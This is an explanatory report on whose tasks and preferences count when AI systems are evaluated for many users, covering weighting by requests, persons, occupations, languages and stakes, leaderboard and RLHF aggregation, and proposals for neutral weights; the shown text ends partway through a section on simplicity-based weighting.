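# Whose tasks count when an AI system is judged good for many users

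## What has to be decided before a model can be called good for many users

A general-purpose AI system may write code for one person, explain algebra to another and answer a question about a medicine for a third, and it rarely does all of this equally well. Developers and buyers still want to know which system is better overall, so evaluators give them an overall score. To compute it, evaluators have to decide how much each kind of user counts. Scholars have studied problems of this form since the eighteenth century, in the field now called social choice theory, which examines how the preferences or interests of many people combine into one collective judgment.

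The AI systems in this report are mostly large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then answer requests in ordinary language. A task is work that a user asks such a system to do and whose result someone can score.

### Three models and three groups of users

Suppose an evaluator compares three models, X, Y and Z, on tasks from three user groups. A user group is a set of people whose tasks and preferences are similar enough to share one row in a table. Group A consists of programmers at work, group B of students, and group C of people who ask health questions in a language with little text for models to train on. The imaginary scores run from 0 to 100.

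| User group | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Share of requests | Share of persons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: programmers | 90 | 70 | 64 | 80% | 50% |
| B: students | 50 | 78 | 66 | 15% | 40% |
| C: health questions | 45 | 40 | 62 | 5% | 10% |

Each group has a different best model, so the evaluator cannot name an overall winner without deciding how much weight each group gets. Three options look reasonable: counting every request equally, every person equally, or every group equally. If every request counts equally, model X averages 0.80 × 90 + 0.15 × 50 + 0.05 × 45 = 81.75. The other averages are calculated the same way.

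| What counts equally | Weights of A, B and C | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 80%, 15%, 5% | 81.75 | 69.7 | 64.2 | X |
| Persons | 50%, 40%, 10% | 69.5 | 70.2 | 64.6 | Y |
| Groups | one third each | 61.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 | Z |

The models are the same in every row, and only how much each user counts differs. The average programmer in this example sends a little over four times as many requests as the average student, so counting requests gives the programmer more than four times the student's weight. If the groups are weighted equally, one person with a health question counts as much as five programmers. A small change in the mix of users would also reverse Model Y's win. If programmers were 52% of users and students 38%, X would lead by 70.3 to 70.0, and a survey of who uses a product could easily be wrong by that much.

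In general form, the overall score of a model $m$ is a weighted sum:

$$S(m) = \sum_g w_g \, s_g(m), \qquad w_g \ge 0, \qquad \sum_g w_g = 1.$$

Here $s_g(m)$ is the model's score for group $g$, and $w_g$ is that group's weight in the result. Filling in this formula requires four decisions.

One decision is which people to include in the evaluation and which tasks represent them. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from everyone a system will affect, including people who don't type requests into it. Some of these people, such as small children, may need someone to speak for them.

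Another decision is what scale to use for the scores. Adding scores makes sense only if ten points for a programmer and ten points for a patient represent comparable amounts of benefit, and nothing in the table guarantees that they do.

An evaluator also has to choose an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many scores or rankings into one. Taking the sum is one such rule. Another is maximin, which picks the option whose worst-off group does best. Here it picks Z, because Z's lowest score is 62, while X's is 45 and Y's is 40.

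The weights are the remaining decision, and the only one that appears in the formula as numbers.

### Where scores and weights come from in practice

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a method of scoring them, and a benchmark index is one number that combines a model's results on several such tests. The testing company Artificial Analysis describes a current example in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The index combines nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general ability), each weighted at 25%. This is the weighted sum again, with tests in place of user groups. The tests are mainly in English, and the company reports multilingual performance separately, so a model's skill in the language of group C adds nothing to the index. Averaging of this kind is so common that *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) uses an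 earlier paper's phrase for it, "unspoken utilitarian principles", after the ethical view that adds up everyone's gains and losses.

Artificial Analysis has in effect run the second table's experiment on real tests. Its profession-specific indexes, documented in *Capability Indexes Methodology*, reuse largely the same evaluations but weight them by how often each capability appears in the real work of a field. AutomationBench-AA, a test of office workflows that run across several business applications, counts for 5% of the general index and 5% of the legal one, but for 35% of the index for strategy and operations. Coding tests make up a quarter of the general index and are absent from the legal and healthcare indexes. Weighting by frequency is closer to counting requests than to counting people. Both methods give little weight to a task that a nurse does once a year, however much depends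 on it.

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models. Some leaderboards use benchmark scores and others use votes. On Arena, formerly LMArena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then reveals the names. Arena's *FAQ* says visitors may submit as many requests and votes as they like. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes the site's scoring method, which corrects for some pairs of models meeting more often than others but not for some people voting more often than others. People who vote more therefore have more influence on the ranking, much as people who make more requests have more influence on the first row of averages above.

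A vote records only which of two things someone preferred, so the operator needs a way to turn votes into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model in which every item $i$ has a score $r_i$, and the chance that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

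Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to all of them changes no prediction (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The formula does not include the judge's identity. Suppose all the programmers in the example prefer a terse answer and everyone else prefers a step-by-step one. If each person casts one vote, the split is 50 to 50 and the two answers get the same score. If the same people, with the same preferences, instead vote in proportion to the requests they make, the split is 80 to 20 and the terse answer leads by the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4.

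A reward model uses the same formula to score single answers. A developer recruits people, called annotators, to compare two answers to a request and mark the better one. The developer then takes a language model, adds a small final layer so that it outputs one number instead of text, and adjusts the model until preferred answers tend to score above rejected ones. The resulting model can score answers that no human has judged. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) lists three kinds of extrapolation this requires: to new answers, to new requests, and from the annotators to the wider population of users. The last kind affects who counts, because if no annotator is like the people in group C, the developer is relying on other people's judgments to guess what group C would prefer.

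Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model in training. In reinforcement learning generally, a system acts in an environment, receives a score for what it did, and changes to earn higher scores. Lambert breaks RLHF into three steps. The developer first trains a language model to follow requests, then trains a reward model on human comparisons, and finally adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. RLHF made the success of ChatGPT possible, and it is now one part of a longer process called post-training. Another part is reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers set weights there too, when they decide how many coding problems and how many other tasks to include. Weights matter more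 in training than on a leaderboard because they affect how the finished system responds to every user, including those who never look at a ranking.

### Social choice theory and how researchers apply it to AI

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines its subject as the study of collective decision procedures and mechanisms. In the standard set-up, each voter provides some input about a set of options, often a ranking from best to worst. Theorists call the full list of inputs a profile, and an aggregation rule assigns a collective result to every profile. Even basic rules can give voters different weights. Weighted majority rule for two options, for example, counts each vote as +1 or −1, multiplies it by that voter's weight, and uses the sign of the sum to determine the result.

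Rankings carry only ordinal information, which is which option is better for a voter, while scores can also carry cardinal information, which is how much better it is. This difference changes the winner in the running example. With weights by person, groups A and C do better with model X and group B does better with model Y, so a weighted majority of 60% to 40% favours X. But the weighted average favours Y, by 70.2 to 69.5, because the students' 28-point gain from Y, once weighted, is larger than the programmers' 20-point loss and group C's 5-point loss combined.

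To use sizes in this way, an evaluator needs interpersonal comparability, which means being able to say that one person gains more, or is better off, than another. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought such comparisons were meaningless. He also proved that no rule based only on individual people's rankings can meet a short list of modest conditions. The economist Amartya Sen concluded that judging which outcomes are better for society may require more information than those rankings provide. Calling a model good for many users is a judgment of this kind.

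Even with the voters and their weights fixed, the outcome can depend on the voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which each of three established voting rules ranks a different option first. Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* therefore treats the choice of method for combining preferences as a value judgment in its own right.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) apply the ordinal–cardinal distinction to AI. They call a benchmark cardinal if it averages the scores and ordinal if it uses only each model's rank on each task. Theirs is one of several recent papers that treat training and evaluation as elections, though the papers differ on who the voters are.

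| Setting | Voters | Options | What a voter supplies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Annotators | Answers to a request | Choices between two answers | Halpern and colleagues |
| Leaderboard with votes | Users | Models | Choices between two models' answers | Haghtalab and colleagues |
| Benchmark with many tasks | Tasks | Models | A score or a rank for each model | Zhang and Hardt |
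| Benchmark with several metrics | Metrics, such as accuracy or speed | Models | A ranking of the models on one dataset | Gordienko and colleagues |

Tasks represent people who want that kind of work done, and metrics represent people who care about qualities such as speed. Treating tasks and metrics as equal voters does not treat those people equally. For example, a benchmark might have six programming tasks, three study tasks and one health task, with the three models scoring as in the first table. Weighting the ten tasks equally gives programming 60% of the total weight, study 30% and health 10%, and X wins with 73.5 points. Whoever chose the tasks also set these weights, perhaps without meaning to.

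*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) treats users as voters and a system's possible outputs as candidates. Training also differs from an election, though, because there are too many possible outputs to list on a ballot. Developers therefore show annotators a few pairs and use the reward model to judge the rest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares the formula that training minimises to a "hidden ballot box", since minimising it settles disagreements among annotators without an announced voting rule.

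An overall winner may be unnecessary when people can use different models. In the running example, the average score per person would be 82.4 if each group used its own best model, compared with 70.2 if everyone used Y, the best single model by that count. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, argue along these lines for replacing a single ranking with a set of winners that suit different people. But users have to find the model that suits them, and a single ranking can make that harder. Haghtalab and colleagues imagine six models that 60% of users rank in one order and the other 40% in reverse. A Bradley–Terry leaderboard reproduces the majority's order, so a user in the minority who tries only the top three will try the three they like least. There are also cases where everyone must share one model. A school that buys one system for all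 its pupils, or a developer that trains one model for everybody, cannot give each group its favourite and has to weigh the groups against each other.

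## Deciding whose tasks enter the count

An evaluator weighing groups of users against each other needs a unit to count. The running example has used requests, persons and whole groups. Published evaluations also count by occupation, by language and, less often, by how much depends on a task. All of these methods assign weights to tasks, so it helps to settle first what makes a task deserve any weight.

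### Whether a task can be a voter

A test can be a voter in the formal sense, as in the benchmarks that Zhang and Hardt treat as elections, but giving every test an equal vote is hard to justify. Elections usually give voters equal votes because each voter is a person with an equal claim to be heard, and a test has no such claim. Splitting one programming test into two shorter ones gives programming twice as many votes, although no programmer's needs have changed.

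It makes more sense to treat a task as evidence of how well a model serves the people who need that task done. The task's weight then comes from those people:

$$w_t \propto \sum_i c_i \, n_{it} \, v_{it}$$

Here $n_{it}$ is how often person $i$ needs task $t$, $v_{it}$ is how much depends on it each time, and $c_i$ is how much the evaluator counts that person. The sign $\propto$ means the evaluator then rescales the weights to sum to 1. An evaluator who counts requests sets every $c_i$ and $v_{it}$ to 1 and uses the number of recorded requests for $n_{it}$. An evaluator who counts persons chooses each $c_i$ so that every person's weights add up to the same total.

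The person who needs a task done may not be the one who asks for it. If a nurse has a chatbot translate a discharge letter, the translation matters most to the patient. An evaluator might also believe that some tasks, such as documenting a dying language, have value beyond what they do for anyone in particular. The evaluator can add a term for that value, but has to defend the term separately.

### Requests or persons

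The case for counting requests is that each one is an occasion on which a model helps or fails somebody, and a person who relies on the model all day has more riding on its quality than one who opens it once a month. But counting this way puts no limit on one person's influence, and requests vary widely in size. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its method with a message that reads only "10 more", a follow-up to a request for things to do with teenagers. A count of messages gives that message the same weight as a request for a complete business plan.

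Their study, by economists at OpenAI and two universities, used a language model to classify about 1.1 million conversations from consumer accounts, so no human had to read them. They also drew two samples from a subset of about 130,000 users. One has 1.58 million messages and represents each user in proportion to how much that user writes. The other takes at most six messages from anyone. In the proportional sample, a person who sent 600 messages counts about a hundred times as much as a person who sent six, while in the capped sample they count equally. So a provider can come close to counting people with little effort, but the usage figures that providers publish are mostly shares of messages.

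OpenAI now updates such figures regularly. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026 and covers accounts that individuals manage, from the free plan to the most expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical advice makes up 28.1% of messages, writing 21% and coding help 4.6%. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, puts information seeking at one message in five. An evaluator who still used the July 2024 shares would give writing about 60% too much weight. The measurements are also a little uncertain. Chatterji and colleagues put writing at 36% for July 2024, two points above the newer figure of 34%, and a two-point shift was enough to change the winner in the running example.

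The choice of product matters far more than this. The Decoder reported, using Anthropic's data, that coding made up 35% of use on Claude.ai in February 2026. That is more than seven times its share on ChatGPT. *State of AI* (2026) studies traffic through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It measures use in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of the tokens for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, while Claude's traffic was mainly coding and other structured work.

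These distributions do influence evaluations. ByteDance's research team Seed designed its test suite around ChatGPT's users. In an appendix to its *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026), the team takes ChatGPT's use cases as "a representative baseline for general usage patterns", notes that information seeking, text editing and tutoring come first, and maps the common uses onto categories of benchmarks. The card lists the results benchmark by benchmark, so usage affects which tests are in the suite but not how the results are combined. The team left its internal health results out of the card, citing data privacy, so a reader who cares about people like group C learns nothing about them from the health tests, even if they make up a large share of users.

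The same team's business customers use its models quite differently. Bytedance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports that, among those in mainland China who agreed to share data, the largest single use was processing and analysing unstructured information, such as customer feedback. Both distributions can be accurate, because consumers and businesses are different populations, but a suite that matches one will fit the other badly.

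### Occupations and economic value

Evaluators can avoid depending on one company's customers by drawing tasks from across the economy. OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (2025) takes its tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors that contribute heavily to US gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what the economy produces. Within those sectors, its designers looked for occupations with large total wages and mostly digital work. Each occupation supplies the same number of tasks, so each makes up 1/44, or about 2.3%, of a plain average over tasks. Economic value therefore affects which occupations are included but not how much each one counts.

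Wages and output are public figures, and they do not depend on how good today's models are. They also partly reflect benefit, because an hour saved on well-paid work is worth more to whoever pays for it. But a person who earns twice as much does not have twice the claim to a useful assistant, and most use of chatbots by individuals is not for paid work. Work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer ChatGPT requests, according to *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026). Use outside paid work can still be valuable. Chatterji and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI was worth at least $97 billion to US consumers in 2024, over and above what they paid. In the running example, neither homework nor a question about one's own medicine is paid work, so weighting by wages would leave only the programmers, and model X would win with 90 points.

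Counting by occupation also requires knowing users' occupations, which usage logs show poorly. In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) linked a survey of about 9,700 users to their sessions. Computer and mathematical occupations made up roughly 30% of respondents and a similar share of Claude use, compared with 4% of US employment. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, probably because managers use Claude for other things. A log sorted by task would therefore make managers look rare among users. Drivers, cooks and construction workers make up a smaller share of both the survey and the sessions than of the workforce.

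Weighting tasks by tokens means weighting them partly by pay. Anthropic found that conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations use about twice as many tokens as those from the worst-paid third. There are large exceptions. For example, pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens. A question about whether two drugs are safe together can be very short.

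### Languages

A model that handles a language badly fails its speakers on every task at once, and many of them cannot simply switch to another. This is the argument for making languages a unit in their own right. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, give a formula that moves smoothly between counting speakers and counting languages. If $n_l$ is the number of people who speak language $l$, its weight is

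$$d_l^{(\tau)} = \frac{n_l^{\tau}}{\sum_{l'} n_{l'}^{\tau}}.$$

Dividing by the sum over all languages makes the weights add up to 1. With $\tau = 1$, a language's weight is proportional to its number of speakers, so every person counts equally. All languages have the same weight when $\tau = 0$. The overall score is the weighted sum of how well the technology works in each language.

The formula works for any groups of known size. Applied to the three groups in the running example, with their shares of persons as $n$, it gives these results:

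| $\tau$ | Weights of A, B and C | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 40%, 10% | 69.5 | 70.2 | 64.6 | Y |
| 0.5 | 42.7%, 38.2%, 19.1% | 66.1 | 67.3 | 64.4 | Y |
| 0 | one third each | 61.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 | Z |

For $\tau = 0.5$, the weights are the square roots of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 (0.707, 0.632 and 0.316), each divided by their sum, 1.656. The table shows them as percentages. In this example, group C's favourite, Z, wins only when $\tau$ falls below about 0.14, where the evaluator counts the groups almost equally.

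The exponent $\tau$ is easier to judge by its effect on individual speakers. A language's weight divided by its number of speakers is proportional to $n_l^{\tau - 1}$. If one language has a thousand speakers and another has a billion, each speaker of the smaller language counts a million times as much as each speaker of the larger one at $\tau = 0$, and a thousand times as much at $\tau = 0.5$. Few people would defend the millionfold difference as fair to individuals, though someone might defend it as a way of keeping languages alive, which is the kind of value that needs its own term in the formula.

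Blasi and colleagues also used the formula to ask which languages developers should improve first. Counting by speaker favoured Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish, which technology already served fairly well. Balancing speakers against languages raised the priority of populous but neglected languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba. Moving further towards equal weight for each language raised the priority of North Sami and Warlpiri, which have small communities. The performance data are from 2021 and are a poor guide to current models, but the order of priorities would still depend on $\tau$. Performance can also vary within a language. The same study found that question answering worked about 10% less well for speakers of Coastal Swahili in Tanzania than for Swahili speakers in Kenya. No value of $\tau$ will show this difference if the evaluator gives Swahili a single row.

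### What is at stake

All the units so far treat two tasks alike if they come up equally often for people who count equally. This is hard to accept when one task is writing a party invitation and the other is working out a child's dose of medicine. Weighting by stakes multiplies each task by how much depends on it, which is $v_{it}$ in the formula for task weights.

The multiplier needed for Z to win depends on whether the evaluator counts requests or people. If the evaluator counts requests in the running example, a health question has to matter about 22 times as much as a programming or study request before Z overtakes X. If the evaluator counts people, a multiplier of about 4 is enough. With a multiplier between 2.4 and 3.9, X wins instead. X is the programmers' favourite and serves group C badly, but it does slightly better than Y on health questions, so a small increase in group C's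 weight helps it.

The profession indexes by Artificial Analysis show how poorly a task's frequency can match its stakes. Their frequency weights draw on a list of work activities in the style of O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. In the healthcare index, 10% of the score is for not making things up, which the company describes as avoiding fabricated drug interactions, doses or guidelines. In the legal index, 15% is for avoiding fabricated case citations and statutes. These weights may correctly reflect how often clinicians and lawyers meet such problems. If they ranked harm, healthcare would seem to deserve the higher weight, though invented citations can also ruin a case.

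Few evaluators weight tasks by stakes because there is no agreed scale for them. Evaluators can count how often a task occurs from a log, but a multiplier of 4 or 22 is a judgment about how bad different failures are for different people, and whoever sets it can determine which system wins. Leaving stakes out avoids arguing over the multipliers, but it amounts to setting them all to 1, which is no better supported.

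### Why usage is a poor guide to need

Logs record what people asked for, and people stop asking for things that a system does badly. Bytedance Seed reports that manufacturing, the car industry and communications each make up less than 1% of use by its business customers in mainland China, "perhaps due to the capability shortcomings" of its earlier models. In the same model card, the team uses logs to set priorities. It finds that developers mostly use its models to work on the visible parts of websites, and concludes that models should get better at the programming languages used for that work. Each step is reasonable, but together they can form a loop in which a field gets little attention because people in it gave up on the system early.

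In the running example, suppose everyone has to use X, and group C makes half as many requests because X's answers to them are poor. Group C's share of requests drops from 5% to 2.6%, and X's average over requests rises from 81.75 to 82.7. The average rises even though the model has not changed, because fewer of the requests now come from the people it served worst.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains why sensible people might leave even when an AI system could help them. His model describes users who know roughly how good a system is on average but cannot tell how reliable it is on their particular task. He compares the system to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where long spans are dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge walks 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span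 underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who tolerates at most 6 metres will stay off the bridge and miss the short spans that would have been safe.

Gans writes the benefit of using the system on a task as $1 - \sigma^2/q$, where $\sigma^2$ is the expected squared error and $q$ is the gain from a correct answer divided by the loss from an error. Not using the system is worth 0. A user who cannot see $\sigma^2$ for a particular task uses the system only if the average $\sigma^2$ is below $q$. If only the loss from an error doubles, $q$ halves and the user tolerates half as much error. Gans did not test this theoretical model on logs, but it suggests that users first stop making requests for tasks where mistakes do the most harm. Weighting by requests would then undercount high-stakes tasks for two reasons, because it ignores the stakes and because users make fewer requests for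 those tasks.

Heavy and long-standing users skew the figures in a different direction, and early adopters gain weight the longer they stay. Six months after signing up, ChatGPT users send 50% more messages a day than at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). That analysis excludes people who sent nothing in the four weeks after opening an account.

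Money and access also affect who uses AI systems. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic put Claude use relative to population at 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria, where 1 would mean a country's share of use matched its share of people. Its January 2026 report found that GDP per capita still explained the uneven adoption well. Nigeria's low figure is unlikely to mean that Nigerians need medical or legal information only a fifth as much as the average person.

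Even for heavy users, the tasks they do most often with a system may not be the most important ones. A study of 207,049 research sessions on Claude, released by Anthropic in November 2026, found that 33.7% were for data analysis. But the scientists surveyed rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*.

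Logs still have an advantage over most alternatives because they record what people did. Chatterji and colleagues mention an estimate, drawn from online posts and articles, that therapy and companionship are the most common use of generative AI, but relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages in their own data. Independent checks are difficult because the logs belong to the companies. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a handful of labs hold such data and that the public collections lean towards casual use. An evaluator can reduce the bias by taking each group's size from a source independent of the system, such as a census or employment statistics, and using logs only to learn what tasks the group's members bring.

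### Users, paid judges and everyone else affected

Discussions of "users" often conflate people who type requests, people whom a developer pays to judge answers, and people who do neither but are affected by the system. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) counts more than a billion users for ChatGPT alone. The paid judges are a far smaller group, but they have a large influence because reward models learn from their choices.

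In the early years of RLHF, researchers hired judges wherever they could do so quickly. Conitzer and colleagues list the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, the freelance site Upwork and the data companies Scale AI and Lionbridge. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Newer public datasets draw on broader groups. For *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and released almost 200,000 comparisons of answers by annotators from five countries. This is a large improvement on 40 contractors, but none of the surveyed countries has Spanish or Arabic as its main language. According to OpenAI, those two and Portuguese are the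 leading languages on ChatGPT after English. Arena's voters are a different kind of pool because they are unpaid and self-selected.

Paying a representative set of judges would still leave out people who are affected by the system but don't use it. An employer may use a chatbot to summarise job applications, and the applicants never see it. Anthropic interviewed people in 159 countries and 70 languages for *What 81,000 people want from AI*, including a technical support specialist in the United States whose employer wanted to replace them with an AI system. All of the interviewees were Claude users, so someone who lost the same job but had never used Claude could not take part.

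Including affected non-users requires new scores as well as new weights. A user who asks for convincing fake reviews may be delighted with the result, but the shoppers who read them are worse off, so the same answer deserves a high score from the user and a low score from the shoppers. In the running example's table, affected non-users would need their own row, and its scores could not come from logs of user satisfaction.

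When a developer cannot ask everyone, Conitzer and colleagues suggest drawing a representative sample of stakeholders, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting stakeholders elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. To reach non-users, the organisers would have to start from something like a census or an electoral roll instead of a list of accounts. The proposal also takes the stakeholders as given, so someone has to decide separately how strongly a system must affect a person before that person gets a say.

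## Whether any set of weights is neutral

Counting by request, person, occupation or language gives different results, and each method favours somebody. An evaluator may therefore look for weights that don't depend on anyone's opinion about whose tasks matter. The obvious choice is to weight all tasks equally. Theorists have also considered averaging over every possible problem, and giving simpler problems more weight.

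### Equal weights and duplicate tasks

Equal weights seem neutral because they don't favour any task on the list, but they depend on how someone drew up the list. In the running example, Z wins when each group's test counts for a third. Suppose the evaluator splits the programming test into two shorter tests, and every model scores the same on both as it did on the original. Each of the four tests now counts for a quarter, so programming gets half the total weight and X wins. The evaluator could also split one of the other tests:

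| Test split in two | Weights of A, B and C | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | one third each | 61.7 | 62.7 | 64.0 | Z |
| Programming | 50%, 25%, 25% | 68.75 | 64.5 | 64.0 | X |
| Study | 25%, 50%, 25% | 58.75 | 66.5 | 64.5 | Y |
| Health | 25%, 25%, 50% | 57.5 | 57.0 | 63.5 | Z |

The evaluator can make any of the models win by choosing which test to split. This can also happen by accident, because benchmark suites often contain tests that measure nearly the same skill.

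Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, propose weights that discount near-duplicates, which they call clones. They treat each task as a point in a space where similar tasks lie close together, and they ask for a weighting rule that meets five conditions:

- Every task gets some weight.
- Tasks get equal weights if they could swap places without changing any of the distances.
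- Tasks that are almost identical get almost equal weights.
- A small change to the tasks changes the weights only slightly.
- Adding a near-copy of one task hardly affects the weights of tasks far away from it.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that the other conditions conflict with a natural but stricter one, that a task and its near-copies together keep the weight the task had alone. For example, if one task is on its own and three others are very close together some distance away, the stricter condition gives the cluster half the weight. If the three are equally far apart, each gets a sixth. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two get an eighth each and the third gets a quarter, twice the weight of a task almost identical to it.

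Their own rule works like a local election. Around each task they draw a ball of radius $r$. Every location inside at least one ball has one vote, which it divides equally among the tasks within distance $r$. A task's weight is its share of all the votes:

$$g_r(x) = \frac{1}{\text{vol}(B)} \int_{B_r(x)} \frac{dz}{n(z)}$$

Here $B_r(x)$ is the ball around task $x$, $B$ is the union of all the balls, and $n(z)$ is the number of tasks within distance $r$ of location $z$. Calculating the weights exactly is probably too slow for large sets of tasks, but sampling random locations gives an estimate.

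We can apply the rule to the four tests from the split example by placing them on a line, with $r = 1$. The two programming tests are 0.2 apart. The study and health tests are far from every other test, so each has a stretch of length 2 to itself. The stretches around the programming tests overlap and cover 2.2 in total, so each gets 1.1. Dividing by the total of 6.2 gives each programming test 17.7% of the weight and each of the others 32.3%. Z wins again, with 64.0 points to 62.9 for Y and 62.6 for X.

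This result depends on the distance of 0.2, and Berriaud and Wattenhofer let the benchmark's designer choose the distance measure. If the designer judged the programming tests to be 0.6 apart, programming would get 39.4% of the weight and X would beat Z by 64.2 to 64.0. Designers can reasonably disagree about such distances. A measure based on subject matter would put an English question about a medicine close to the same question in Amharic, although a model may answer the first well and the second badly. The designer also chooses the radius, which sets how close two tasks must be before they share any weight.

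A simpler method is to sort the tasks into clusters, give each cluster the same weight and split that weight equally among its tasks. The longer version of the paper, *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025), argues that hard boundaries between clusters lack the smoothness its conditions require. A slight change to a task could move it into another cluster and abruptly change its weight.

Discounting duplicates also makes more sense for tests than for people. A second test of the same skill adds little information, but two programmers with the same needs are still two people. The longer version suggests using the method against fake identities online, where one person runs many accounts. That works only after someone has identified the fake accounts, because ten accounts that behave alike may belong to ten people.

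### An average over all possible problems

Perhaps the trouble with equal weights is that someone has to choose which problems to include, and including every possible problem would avoid that choice. David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorem, published in 1997, shows what happens when one averages over all problems with equal weights. It concerns optimisation, the search for an input that gives a function a good value.

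The theorem assumes a finite set of inputs and a finite set of values. A search method tries inputs one at a time, may use the values it has already seen to choose the next input, and never tries the same input twice. Let $d$ be any list of values that a method could see in its first $m$ steps. For any two methods $a_1$ and $a_2$,

$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where the sum includes every possible function $f$ exactly once. Any measure of success that depends only on the values a method has seen therefore has the same average for both methods. The theorem does not count computing time.

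There are eight possible functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of three inputs. One method tries input 1 and then input 2. Another tries input 1 and uses the result to choose between inputs 2 and 3. Each method finds at least one 1 in six of the eight functions. The second method does no better because, when all eight functions count equally, the first value carries no information about the others.

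Similar counting applies to a test of knowledge. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible answer keys. Any fixed set of answers gets an average of five right across all these keys, whether a doctor chose the answers or they were picked by coin flips. An evaluator who used this average could not rank X, Y and Z.

The theorem implies that an evaluator who wants to rank the three models must give some problems more weight than others. It doesn't imply that the models are equally useful, because nearly all of the 1,024 answer keys are wrong about the world, and patients need answers that match the correct one.

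### Weighting by simplicity

If the list of problems is infinite, equal weights are not even possible. Any positive weight, repeated forever, adds up to more than 1, and a weight of zero adds up to zero. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, respond by giving simple problems more weight. They wanted to define machine intelligence, and did not set out to measure benefit to users. Their weights are still a candidate for neutrality because they rest on the theory of computation, which Legg and Hutter regard as independent of any particular culture. The measure is

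$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi.$$

An agent $\pi$ acts in an environment $\mu$, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward it can expect there. The set $E$ contains every environment whose behaviour a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $K(\mu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The measure is again a weighted sum of scores, with each $V_\mu^\pi$ weighted by $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

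Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58. An agent in an unfamiliar environment faces the same choice, and a test that gives simple environments more weight will on average reward it for choosing the simple explanation. The measure also penalises narrow skill. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would get a very low score because chess has little weight and it can do nothing else.

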